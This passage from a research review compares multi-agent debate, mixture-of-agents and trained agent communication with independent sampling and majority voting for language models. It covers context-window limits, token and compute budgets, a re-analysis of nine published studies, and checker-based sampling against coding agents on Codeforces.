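With Llama3.1-8B, the vote averaged 72.4%, the best debate 69.9% and a single answer 62.0%. Debate led on only two tests with this model, formal logic (by one question) and preference judgments. The researchers also ran the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and sentence completion. It scored 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with the best debate on GSM8K, and the two methods tied on sentence completion.

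### Nine answers each, on 23 models

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, gave both methods the same number of answers. Three agents debated for three rounds, counting the opening answers as a round, which makes nine answers per question. The rival was a vote over nine independent samples from the same model. They ran this comparison on 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, using 100 problems for each of the main tests. The averages over all models were:

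| Test | One answer | Nine-sample vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.5% | 62.8% | 60.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.1% | 54.9% | 54.3% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer wherever there was room for improvement, but it did not beat voting. Among the first four tests, the difference between debate and voting was statistically significant only on CommonsenseQA, where voting did better. Debate had led on CommonsenseQA, among other tests, in the experiments of Choi and colleagues, which suggests that the extra calls had helped debate there.

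The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but the debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because its agents reread their peers' answers in every round. With the same total, the vote could have used about 30 samples instead of nine.

During the discussions, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%, so the exchange was not neutral, unlike in the counting model of Choi and colleagues. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% for a vote on the opening answers to 87.2% after one exchange, but only to 87.4% after a second. Six more independent samples improved the result about as much as the two exchanges did.

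Ferreira and colleagues also found two faults in their own set-up, one that disadvantaged debate and one that disadvantaged voting. The first arose because a debate's transcript grows with every round, and models that reason at length can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. When this happened, five models returned empty final answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. Debate had trailed voting by 1.84 points in a pooled comparison, but the gap shrank to 0.06 after the researchers reran the affected cases with a larger window.

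The other fault affected GPQA Diamond, where debate at first led by 3.2 points. Eight reasoning models were limited to 4,096 thinking tokens instead of the intended 40,960. This cut off many of the independent samples in the middle of a derivation, while debaters in later rounds could finish sooner by building on their peers' answers. With the full limit, debate trailed by 0.6 points.

A similar fault may remain in the MMLU-Pro results. For three Qwen3.5 models, the nine-sample vote scored 8 to 11 points below a single answer, and voting alone is unlikely to lower the score that much. Without these three models, the vote's average lead over debate grows from 2.0 to about 2.8 points.

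### When reading uses up the room for reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues turned this crowding of the window into a mathematical model. An agent has W tokens for everything it reads and writes. If the question takes q tokens, fixed instructions take c and each peer's message takes m, an agent in a group of n has

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for its own reasoning. An independent sample reads no messages, so it keeps W − q − c.

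Suppose the question and instructions take 200 tokens together, each message takes 300, and each agent in a group reads every other agent's message. In a window of 2,000 tokens, an independent sample has 1,800 tokens for reasoning, while an agent in a group of five has 600 and an agent in a group of eight has none. In a window of 16,000 tokens, the independent sample has 15,800 and the agent in the group of five has 14,600, because the messages take up little of the window.

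How much the lost room matters depends on the length of a typical solution. Nguyen and colleagues cut off a single agent's reasoning at different lengths and measured its accuracy. It stayed near zero until there was enough room for a solution, then rose steeply and levelled off. They describe the curve as

p_max · g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ),

where p_max is the accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the length at which the agent reaches half of it, and κ sets how steep the rise is. With p_max = 0.9, g₀ = 400 and κ = 3, an agent with 1,800 tokens is right 89% of the time and an agent with 600 tokens 69% of the time.

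Debate can beat a vote among the same number of agents only if reading the other agents' messages raises p_max enough to make up for the context space those messages take up. In this example's small window, p_max would have to rise by 0.25, which would take it above 1, so debate cannot win. In the large window, almost any increase would be enough.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran both methods with five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500), MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. They varied the window and the group size, which gave 980 settings. In each setting, the vote had as many samples as the debate had agents, every call had the same window, and the agents in the debate revised their answers once.

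The vote matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings, though many of these were near ties. In a statistical test on the same data, the vote was clearly ahead in 57% of settings, debate in 0.5%, and neither in the other 42.5%. A single agent did at least as well as the debating group in 47% of settings.

The vote's lead shrank as the window grew, as the model predicts. At 1,200 tokens, the vote led by 42 points on average, and by 13.7 points when settings in which messages had used up nearly all the window were excluded. By 6,000 tokens the lead was below one point, and in the one case extended to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it was indistinguishable from zero. The 93% therefore partly reflects how many small windows the researchers chose to test.

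They also measured directly whether reading a peer's answer raises p_max when the room for reasoning is held constant. In four combinations of model and task, the effect was small, positive in some and negative in others. Reading peers' answers therefore seems to make little difference to these models when they have plenty of room for reasoning.

A window of 1,200 tokens is tiny by current standards, but models that reason at length can fill most of a large one too. In the GPQA runs of Ferreira and colleagues, three agents with 40,960 thinking tokens each produced prompts of 100,000 to 112,000 tokens by the third round, in a window of 131,072. Agents can avoid much of this by passing on short summaries or final answers instead of full reasoning. If messages take no room from an agent's reasoning (m = 0), the formula predicts no such collapse.

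### Counting tokens or counting time

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared voting and debate using Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, counting every token, including those that agents read. From 16 independent samples per question, he computed a curve of voting accuracy against token use. A three-round debate among five agents used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 samples. It scored 56.7%, which is 1.5 points below the curve, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above. Because the debate used more tokens than all 16 samples, he had to extend the curve to make this comparison. With a later pool of 24 samples, the gap was 2.6 points.

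A two-layer version of mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below the voting curve (interval 2.8 to 11.8 points below). Its token use was within the range of the original pool.

The same experiment tested whether the content of the messages mattered by replacing each peer's message with an answer to a different question, cut or repeated to the same length. The agents still scored 55.0%, so relevant messages raised the score by 1.7 points, or about four questions out of 250.

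Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on the same benchmark in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and compared methods by estimated computing time, up to about 20 times that of one chain of reasoning. One chain scored 64.3%. The best vote, with ten samples, scored 68.7%. The best debate, with four agents and two rounds, scored 70.0%. The best mixture-of-agents, with five answers in each of three layers and a final merging call, scored 71.4%.

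One possible explanation is the choice of resource. A graphics processor can read many input tokens at once but has to write output tokens one after another. With the formulas and hardware that Wunderlich and colleagues assume, writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one. A debate therefore equals fewer samples when the budget is measured in computing time. The fifteen-call debate in the treasure chest example equals about 18 samples by this measure, compared with about 42 in tokens and 22 in money.

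But the choice of resource can't explain much of the disagreement, because more samples would hardly have improved the vote in their experiment, which had stopped improving at around ten.

The two experiments' results for debate may be consistent. A lead of 1.3 points lies well within Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's interval, and it is small compared with the margin of about three points either way on each accuracy in the larger experiment. Wunderlich and colleagues compared the best setting of each method, chosen on the same questions they used for scoring. Voting has one number to adjust, while debate and mixture-of-agents each have two, which gave them more chances of a lucky result.

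The results for mixture-of-agents do conflict, and luck is a less convincing explanation there because several neighbouring settings did well. A small one, with three answers and one merging call, scored 70.1% using four calls, while the best vote used ten. Differences in merging ability between the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models don't seem to explain the conflict. When Wunderlich and colleagues used the 8-billion model only for the final merging of the large model's answers, accuracy was still 69.6%. The quality of the answers being merged mattered far more, since accuracy was only 52.9% with small models in the earlier layers and a large one at the end.

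They recommend voting when the budget is at most three times the computation of one chain, and mixture-of-agents for larger budgets.

### A small lead with GPT-4o

In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) tested debate on a benchmark of 1,610 online shopping products. OpenAI's GPT-4o saw a product's picture, title and category and chose an attribute, such as the neckline of a dress, from a list of options. A single answer was right 85.68% of the time. Voting over ten answers raised accuracy to 86.69%, and a five-round debate between two agents, which also takes ten calls, raised it to 87.91%.

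The debate figure of 87.91% needs correcting because it does not appear to be the score of any one debate. Huang and Caragea also list the accuracy after each round in five product categories, and taking the best round separately in each category gives 87.91%. For example, the clothing score comes from round five and the home products score from round three. Choosing rounds this way requires already having the answer key.

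The paper reports an overall score of 86.83% for the full five-round debate, but the category scores in the same row average 87.2% when weighted by the number of products. Depending on which figure is used, the debate's lead over the vote is between 0.1 and 0.5 points, or two to eight products.

A shorter debate, in which two agents read each other's answers once, did better. It reached 87.42% with four calls, 12 products more than the ten-sample vote. This is stronger evidence for debate than the headline figure, although the researchers identified the best number of rounds only after seeing the results. Using five agents with one exchange, which again takes ten calls, lowered the score to 86.15%, below the vote.

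The task may suit discussion because the agents have to combine a picture with a text, and one agent can point to a detail that another has overlooked. Huang and Caragea give this explanation but did not test it separately.

### Training the messages

In all the experiments so far, the agents were ordinary models with a prompt asking them to consider their peers' answers. Turkcan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models*, trained them to communicate. The system, TalkMesh, works as follows:

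1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. A small trained component, the confidence head, estimates how likely each answer is to be right.
3. The agent with the highest score writes a hint of at most 112 tokens.
4. Agents whose own score is below 0.5, or who have no answer, read the hint and revise. A revision replaces the original only if the confidence head gives it a higher score.
5. A vote weighted by the scores determines the result.

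Training rewarded a message when the agents who read it changed wrong answers to right ones, and penalized it when they changed right answers to wrong ones. In the threshold model's terms, this is meant to raise the rate of corrections and reduce the rate of spoiled answers, and the confidence head acts as an additional checker.

The largest gain over a plain vote among the three models in the main test was for SmolLM3-3B on MATH-500. With 32 agents, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 72.2%. Turkcan's intermediate versions show where the 23 points came from:

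| Method, 32 agents | SmolLM3-3B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | Qwen3.5-0.8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 49.2% | 37.8% | 56.8% |
| Vote weighted by trained scores, no messages | 59.0% | 41.7% | 65.5% |
| Hints and revisions by the untrained model | 66.0% | 45.0% | 68.0% |
| Hints and revisions by the trained model | 72.2% | 46.3% | 70.5% |

For SmolLM3-3B, the trained scores, which need no communication, account for almost ten points. Messages and revisions add seven points without training and another six with training. For the other two models, the scores account for about half of the gain or more.

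The 32-agent comparison does not have a matched budget, because the hint and revisions come on top of the 32 answers. Turkcan's three-agent results are more informative, because the agents write at most six texts between them. With three agents, SmolLM3-3B reached 60.3%, more than the plain vote or the weighted vote with 32 samples. Qwen3-1.7B also scored slightly higher than its 32-sample weighted vote (42.4% against 41.7%), but Qwen3.5-0.8B scored much lower (57.6% against 65.5%).

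Some of the remaining gain may come from the second attempt that a revision allows, rather than from the messages. Answers on MATH-500 were limited to 448 tokens, so an agent that reached the limit got another 448 when it revised. Having low-scoring agents try again without a hint would separate the two effects. The training also used thousands of problems of the same kind as the test, while the voting model was not trained on them. A vote over a model trained on the same problems would be a stronger baseline.

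Despite these reservations, TalkMesh is the best evidence here that communication can beat voting on a shared question. Only doubtful answers change, and a trained judge has to accept each change. Theory suggests that these differences from ordinary debate should matter.

### One long chain of reasoning

Voting and debate both divide computation among several attempts. Tran and Kiela asked whether a single chain of reasoning would use it better. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding the birthplace of a film's director. Every method had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. Prompts did not count toward the limit, so debaters could read each other's answers without using any of it.

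A single chain could use the whole budget. In the debate, two agents shared it between answering and criticising each other, and a further call produced the final answer. In the third method, several agents each had an equal part of the budget and answered independently, and a judge model picked one of their answers. These are the averages over models and two sets of questions:

| Thinking tokens | One chain | Debate | Independent answers with a judge |
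|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |

Debate led at 100 tokens, but this is weak evidence about reasoning because, according to Tran and Kiela, no method produced a useful chain with so few tokens. From 500 tokens upwards, the single chain was either the best method or statistically indistinguishable from the best. At 10,000 tokens, the three methods performed almost equally well.

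This pattern resembles the shared-window results. Dividing a small total budget leaves each attempt too short to reach an answer, but the loss disappears once each part is long enough. This explains why independent answers did so badly here, although they do well when each sample can be as long as it needs to be. The third method also used a judge instead of a vote to select an answer, so the experiment does not show whether voting or debate works better.

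Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, was an exception at 500 tokens. Debate scored higher than the single chain on both sets of questions, 66.0% to 60.0% on the first and 43.5% to 39.1% on the second. But the budgets may not have been equal in practice. Tran and Kiela found that the visible reasoning of a single Gemini call levelled off well below the requested limit, while several calls together produced more under the same limit. When they asked Gemini to analyse ambiguities in the question before answering, the single chain's score fell to 45.0% on the first set but rose to 42.3% on the second.

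### Mixed teams and stronger models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so debate might work better among different models. Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 teams of three models each. Debate was right 88.4% of the time, while voting over nine samples from the same three models was right 89.4% of the time. The difference was almost the same on a second set of problems.

The mixed teams were better at correcting themselves, overturning 63.7% of wrong opening majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But voting also benefits when models make different mistakes, and here it benefited slightly more. Among the weak and middling teams that scored at least ten points higher than their best member alone, debate raised accuracy by 13.5 points on average and voting by 16.4.

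Among larger mixed teams, one result clearly favoured debate. On MMLU, teams of four models that included the weakest model twice scored 2.8 points higher with debate than with voting. This was one of twenty combinations of team type and test, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Giving copies of the same model different roles is an easier way to create variety, but its results are mixed. Choi and colleagues assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist to Qwen2.5-7B. The best debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and the vote 82.4%, but on GSM8K the vote led by 93.7% to 89.0%. Ferreira and colleagues used stranger characters, including a Zen master and a pirate captain, which usually lowered the accuracy of debate. Three nearly identical characters lowered it more than three very different ones, so variety itself did not cause the drop.

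Some evidence suggests that debate works better with more capable models. In the mixed-team experiment, teams of only strong models scored 93.7% with debate and 93.2% with a vote, a small but statistically reliable lead, while debate did worse than voting in most of the weaker combinations. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter model tested by Wunderlich and colleagues also gained a little from exchange. Stronger models may be better at telling good arguments from bad ones, which the theorem in favour of debate requires. But these leads are small, and Wunderlich and colleagues found that some mixture-of-agents settings were also among the most efficient for the 8-billion-parameter model, so size is at most part of the explanation.

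None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026. Turkcan describes two other 2026 papers on frontier models, both favourable to communication. Park and colleagues found that agents that shared verified progress in a common workspace did better than the best independent agent. Pappu and colleagues had teams learn strategies for working together, and on mathematics and physics benchmarks these teams beat a perfect router, a hypothetical selector that returns a right answer whenever any team member has one.

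The second result implies that the teams produced right answers that no member had found alone, because a perfect router's accuracy equals the coverage of the members' answers. But more independent samples would also raise coverage, so a fair comparison would give sampling with voting or selection the same budget as the team's whole discussion.

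## Re-analyses of published comparisons

Published results disagree partly because researchers compare multi-agent systems with different baselines. Many papers report how much a team of agents improves on one answer from one model, which counts the benefit of extra samples as a benefit of communication. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), for example, reports that teams built from the smaller variants of GPT-5.4 averaged 89% on a navigation puzzle, while a single answer from the full GPT-5.4 was right 10% of the time. A plain vote among answers from the full model probably could not close this gap, because the right answer would rarely be the most frequent one. But a longer chain of reasoning or several attempts with a checker might, and a comparison with single answers does not rule out those explanations.

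### Which baseline supports which claim

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-read the tables of nine published studies to see how their results change with the baseline. The tables cover 516 configurations, each a particular multi-agent system run with a particular model on a particular benchmark. He distinguishes four kinds of baseline:

- a single answer
- several independent samples combined without communication, usually by a vote, whose total cost may differ from the team's
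- a system with a matched budget for a named resource, such as thinking tokens
- a curve of accuracy against cost, which shows what independent sampling achieves for the price of the team

The resource can be thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of samples or the use of outside tools. No experiment can equalise all six, so he asks researchers to name, before they see any results, the ones they match.

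Under his rule, communication brought no gain if a baseline scored at least as well as the team while using no more of the named resource. He credits communication with a gain only if the team beats a baseline that used at least as much of that resource. He treats any other result as undetermined. Even if the team wins with equal resource use, it has beaten only that particular baseline, and another method without communication might have done better.

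By this rule, 356 of the 516 configurations (69%) show no gain, 51 (10%) show a gain over a baseline with an equal or larger budget, and 109 (21%) are undetermined. These counts use the reported scores and ignore noise. Sixteen of the 51 gains come from Tran and Kiela's runs with 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning with any method.

### How many samples cost as much as a debate

To apply the rule to tokens, one has to know how many independent samples a debate is worth. Suppose a sample takes c tokens for the prompt and ℓ for the answer, and let r = ℓ/(c + ℓ) be the answer's share of the total. A debate among K agents over T rounds, counting the opening answers as a round, makes KT calls, and each call uses at least as many tokens as one sample. In each of the T − 1 later rounds, all K agents also read K − 1 messages of ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by the tokens in one sample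 gives Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for the equivalent number of samples:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

A debate with five agents and three rounds uses as many tokens as 15 + 40r samples. If the answer is as long as the prompt, r is 0.5 and the total is 35 samples, 15 for the calls themselves and 20 for reading messages. At the same r, a debate with three agents and two rounds uses as many tokens as nine samples.

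The formula assumes that agents read only the previous round. If every prompt repeats all messages from all earlier rounds, including the agent's own, the five-agent debate uses the same budget as 15 + 75r samples, or about 52 at r = 0.5, and the amount of text read grows with the square of the number of rounds.

Actual token use can differ a lot from the estimate. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own five-agent debate on MMLU-Pro, the logged token count equalled that of 22.4 samples, which would correspond to an r of 0.19. He recommends counting tokens with a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, because server logs can leave out parts of a prompt that the server has cached.

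### Results across the nine studies

Three of the nine studies are by Choi and colleagues, Tran and Kiela, and Wunderlich and colleagues. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) and *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) are broad reviews of debate methods. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested teams designed by software. In the other three studies, Kim and colleagues used tasks that require tools, Yang and colleagues allowed every method 16 generated answers, and Ke and colleagues introduced a system called MAS-Orchestra.

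The table gives the team's average lead in percentage points, so negative numbers mean the team did worse. A dash means the audit has no comparison with a single answer.

| Study | What both sides had in equal amounts | Configurations | Lead over one answer | Lead over sampled or matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Agents and samples | 14 | +4.5 | −3.1 |
| Smit and colleagues | Not reported | 28 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
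| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing, or not reported | 180 | −5.8 | −7.3 |
| Ke and colleagues | Not reported | 29 | −2.8 | −7.0 |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | Nothing, but costs recorded | 107 | −0.7 | −4.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Generated answers, roughly | 42 | – | −2.1 |
| Tran and Kiela | Thinking tokens | 96 | – | −0.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Iterations | 18 | – | −4.2 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Computing time, read off curves | 2 | – | +2.0 |

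Five studies report results for both a single answer and a sampled baseline. Sampling beat a single answer in 64 of their 72 distinct combinations of study, benchmark and model. With the studies weighted equally, its average advantage was 3.6 points. This average shows how much better a multi-agent team looks when it is compared with a single answer instead of with sampling, but it does not measure the team's own performance.

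The same five studies allow 318 comparisons of a team with both a single answer and the sampled baseline. The team beat the single answer in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. However, in 38 of those 53, chance could easily have produced the team's lead over the single answer.

The teams scored an average of 4.2 points below the sampled and matched baselines across 474 comparisons, and were not ahead in 74% of them. They were clearly behind in 171 and clearly ahead in 35, and the difference was within the range of noise in the other 268. The average deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines and 1.2 points against matched ones. The matched comparisons come from only two studies, with different tasks and a single chain or agent as the baseline, so the smaller deficit doesn't show that matching budgets helps teams.

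Extra samples can't explain the whole pattern, because the teams also scored 3.2 points lower than a single answer on average. Most of that deficit comes from the study by Zhang and colleagues, which supplies half of those comparisons. In the other four studies, the teams roughly tied with a single answer, so one would expect a stronger baseline to matter most there.

The one positive study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, contributes only two configurations.

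### Choosing the best design after seeing the results

Researchers who try many team designs and report the best one can also find gains that disappear on new questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated designs that were exactly as good as the baseline. The design that scored best out of 20 on a set of 100 questions led the baseline by an average of 6.9 points more on those questions than on new ones. Testing the chosen design on the same questions used to pick it led to a false claim of a gain in 25% of simulations, compared with 2% when it was tested on new questions.

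In the paper by Ke and colleagues that introduced MAS-Orchestra, the system scored on average 8.9 points above a sampled baseline. In later tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues, it scored 2.4 points below one. The two papers share authors, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the drop. They used different models and benchmarks, but it is unknown how much these differences contributed.

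### How far the average applies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi selected the nine studies by hand, the first five without a search protocol, and six of the nine are sceptical audits. By comparison, *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviews 141 studies of debate alone. The 74% therefore applies only to these nine studies, and the share of all multi-agent systems that fail to beat sampling could be quite different.

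The 474 comparisons are also not fully independent, because many teams are compared with the same baseline. If a vote scores too high by luck, every team compared with it looks worse. A statistical model that groups results by study still estimates that teams score lower on average, at about 55% where the baseline scores 60%. For a new study with that baseline, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 47% to 63%, so another study could well find a gain. Adding two hypothetical studies with moderately positive results would be enough to make the confidence interval for the average difference reach zero.

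Some of the deficits may reflect faulty implementations. Zhang and colleagues tested a debate system called AgentVerse with Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks. It scored between 5% and 25%, while a single answer from the same model scored between 40% and 86%. Scores this low look more like the result of a broken pipeline than a weakness of debate. Leaving out this pairing reduces the average deficit from 4.2 to 3.6 points. In their main results table, Jwalapuram and colleagues report the baseline's best score over several runs, which favours the baseline. Excluding their study hardly changes the model's average.

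Better-designed debate procedures might also outperform the ones in the audit. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that common procedures give agents the wrong incentives. Agents assigned opposing positions write misleading messages to win, while agents told to reach a consensus drop informative disagreements. Their collaborative version, in which agents are supposed to give each other truthful and useful information, was better at finding errors than earlier forms of debate. This means that the record of older methods is weak evidence about newer ones, though it doesn't show that the collaborative version would beat a vote.

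### The prompt given to the single model

Smit and colleagues had already raised doubts about debate in 2023. They tested several debate methods, mainly on medical questions, and summarised each method by its best and median score across settings. In the comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted from their results, debate beat the sampled baseline only 21% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues extended the test to five debate methods, nine benchmarks and four models, with about six calls per question for each method. They also tested the single model with only the question and with an instruction to think step by step. With GPT-4o-mini, the debates beat the question-only prompt in 34 of 45 combinations of method and benchmark, which agrees with the original papers. But across all four models, each debate method was significantly better than one step-by-step answer in at most 14% of the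 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with the bare prompt, 74.7% with the debate method of Du and colleagues, 80.7% with one step-by-step answer, and 82.1% with a vote over such answers. Anyone who compared debate only with the bare prompt would conclude that it adds nine points, although adding one sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning adds 15. Zhang and colleagues ran the debates with the code published for each method, so debate may have scored lower partly because of the agents' prompts rather than their exchange.

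With GPT-4o-mini, debate scored higher than voting in only three of the 35 comparisons. Two debate methods led by 1.4 and 2.0 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and another led by 1.8 points on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions.

Zhang and colleagues then mixed models by sending each agent's call at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. With Du and colleagues' method, the mixed team averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9% for Llama alone. The mixed team scored 0.3 to 2.4 points higher than the better single-model team in three of four debate methods, and 1.7 points lower in the fourth.

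Mixing models therefore seems to improve debate, but the baseline again limits the conclusion. The researchers compared the mixed teams with 72.5%, the average score of the two models' step-by-step answers. GPT-4o-mini's nine scores alone average 77.0%, slightly more than the best mixed team. The researchers did not test a vote over answers from both models.

### Teams designed by software and by experts

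Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six systems that design teams of agents automatically. They choose the agents' roles and which agents read which others' work, either for each question or through a search beforehand. The baseline was a vote over five step-by-step answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that a typical team cost 8.1 times as much as a single answer and 1.6 times as much as the vote, but some cost far more. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 with the vote scored 87.3% and cost $46, while MAS-Zero, which redesigns its team repeatedly for each question, scored 86.7% and cost $637.

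The researchers found that in many of these teams, the agents hardly worked together. In one system, the agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. Another system, AFlow, uses practice questions to search for a good workflow. Half of its 14 final workflows ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. For these workflows, the comparison is between two kinds of vote, so it provides little evidence about communication.

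Very hard mathematics was an exception. With GPT-5, five of the six systems beat the vote on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. MAS-Orchestra, which relied mostly on debate for this test, scored 37.6% for $147, while the vote scored 33.9% for $116. The extra $31 would have bought one or two more samples, which probably would not have closed the gap, since going from one sample to five had raised accuracy by only four points. But the lead is about six problems out of 168, so the result is promising at most.

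Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a test that should suit a team. Each of its 588 problems contains a month of stock prices and the trades of several investors, and the task is to find who could have reached a profit target first or last. Their own workflow uses one kind of model call to turn the problem into a structured list, another to extract an investor's prices and dates, and a third to do the calculations. A Python program runs these steps for all investors in parallel and makes the final comparison itself.

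| Model | Five-sample vote | Cost | Expert workflow | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | $478 | 96.5% | $555 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | $15 | 36.1% | $5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | $170 | 22.6% | $245 |

The difference in cost is far too small to explain GPT-5's gain of almost 40 points. The workflow did little to help GPT-4o, which kept making retrieval and calculation mistakes even on the smaller steps.

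This is strong evidence for dividing up a task that has clear, separable parts, but it doesn't isolate the value of communication between agents. The workflow had a plan written by experts, shorter inputs for each call and a program that made the last comparison without error, and the single model had none of these. The program removes one step at which a model could fail, but it isn't a checker, because it never tests whether an agent's result is right.

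A fairer comparison would be with one model that follows the same plan with the same program. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, made a similar comparison for automatically designed workflows in which all agents use the same model. One model that carried out all the steps in a single conversation succeeded as often as the separate agents, at lower cost, because it didn't have to process the shared text again at every step. The result might differ on the stock problems, because the agent that calculates never receives the full price tables, whereas a single conversation would contain them throughout.

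## Experiments where a program can check the answer

For some tasks, a program can separate right answers from wrong ones. A test suite runs code on inputs with known outputs, and a proof checker checks each step of a proof. With a reliable checker, a group of samples succeeds if at least one is correct, even without a majority or a positive margin.

### Coverage and success per dollar

If each sample solves a problem with probability p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

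1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent sample is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k samples is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, this chance is 41% for five samples, 79% for 15 and 96% for 30. Its average over a set of problems is the expected coverage. A vote would fail on a problem with p = 0.1 whenever a single wrong answer is more common than one in ten. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, drew 10,000 samples for each of a set of mathematics problems. On many of them, the right answer appeared but was rare.

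Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derive a rule for spending a fixed budget when a checker is available. Suppose a user can choose among several methods, where one attempt with a given method costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p. The attempts all fail with a probability equal to the product of their separate failure probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which each attempt contributes −ln(1 − p) and uses up c dollars. If the budget is large compared with the cost of one attempt, the best plan is to spend all of it on the method with the highest

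−ln(1 − p) / c.

Suppose a single call costs $0.02 and succeeds with probability 0.1, while a run of a coding agent costs $0.30 and succeeds with probability 0.5. The call scores 5.3 per dollar and the agent 2.3. Fifteen calls cost as much as one agent run, and at least one of them succeeds with probability 0.79, so the agent would have to succeed 79% of the time to be worth its price. A user who repeats attempts until one succeeds spends an average of $0.20 with single calls and $0.60 with the agent.

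The rule applies to one problem at a time and assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. If p is zero on a problem, repetition never helps. This matters when someone applies the rule to a test average. Suppose single calls succeed with probability 0.2 on half of the problems and never on the other half, for an average of 10%. Fifteen calls then solve 48% of the problems, and more calls can't raise this above 50%. An agent that succeeds half the time on every problem solves 50% for $0.30 and 75% for $0.60. On a mixed set like this, it makes sense to start with cheap calls and send the unsolved problems to the agent.

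### Single calls against a coding agent

Dong and Shigida compared the two approaches on 216 problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. The problems covered three divisions of difficulty and were newer than the three models in the test, one of which was OpenAI's o3. There were three ways to spend up to $2 on each problem:

- repeated single calls, each of which wrote a complete program from the problem statement alone
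- one run of SWE-agent, a coding agent that can write, run and debug programs in a terminal
- three separate SWE-agent runs with a third of the budget each

Repeated calls solved more problems than either alternative at every dollar budget, for all three models and in all three divisions. They also did best in a second comparison that allowed each method 50 model calls. Counting calls disadvantages an agent, since one of its calls may only compile a program or change a line. The comparison in dollars is fairer, and repeated calls did better there even though the agent got a discount, through prompt caching, on text that the model had already processed.

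One reason for the result is that an agent rereads its growing transcript at every step. On a problem that Dong and Shigida examined more closely, the agent's cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls. They also had GPT-4.1 label what went wrong in failed runs. The most common label, at 19.3%, was an algorithm too slow for the contest's time limit. Other labels included repeated small changes to the same wrong approach (7.4%) and ineffective debugging (7.0%). An agent that has already written a slow algorithm tends to keep repairing it, while a fresh attempt can start with a different one.

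In all of these comparisons, the official contest judge identified the correct program. A problem counted as solved once Codeforces accepted any submission, so the single calls could produce dozens of wrong programs with no penalty beyond the extra calls. A user without such a judge would have to work out which program to trust. The agent could also submit to the judge, and its prompt stated that it did not need to test a program first. This made the comparison fair, but it also removed much of the value of an agent's ability to test its own work, which matters most when no official judge is available.

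The experiment tested whether reading a failed attempt helps more than starting again, though it did not include agents that talk to each other. Contest judges usually return a verdict or a score without the input on which the program failed, which limits what a model can learn from a failure.

### When earlier attempts are worth reading

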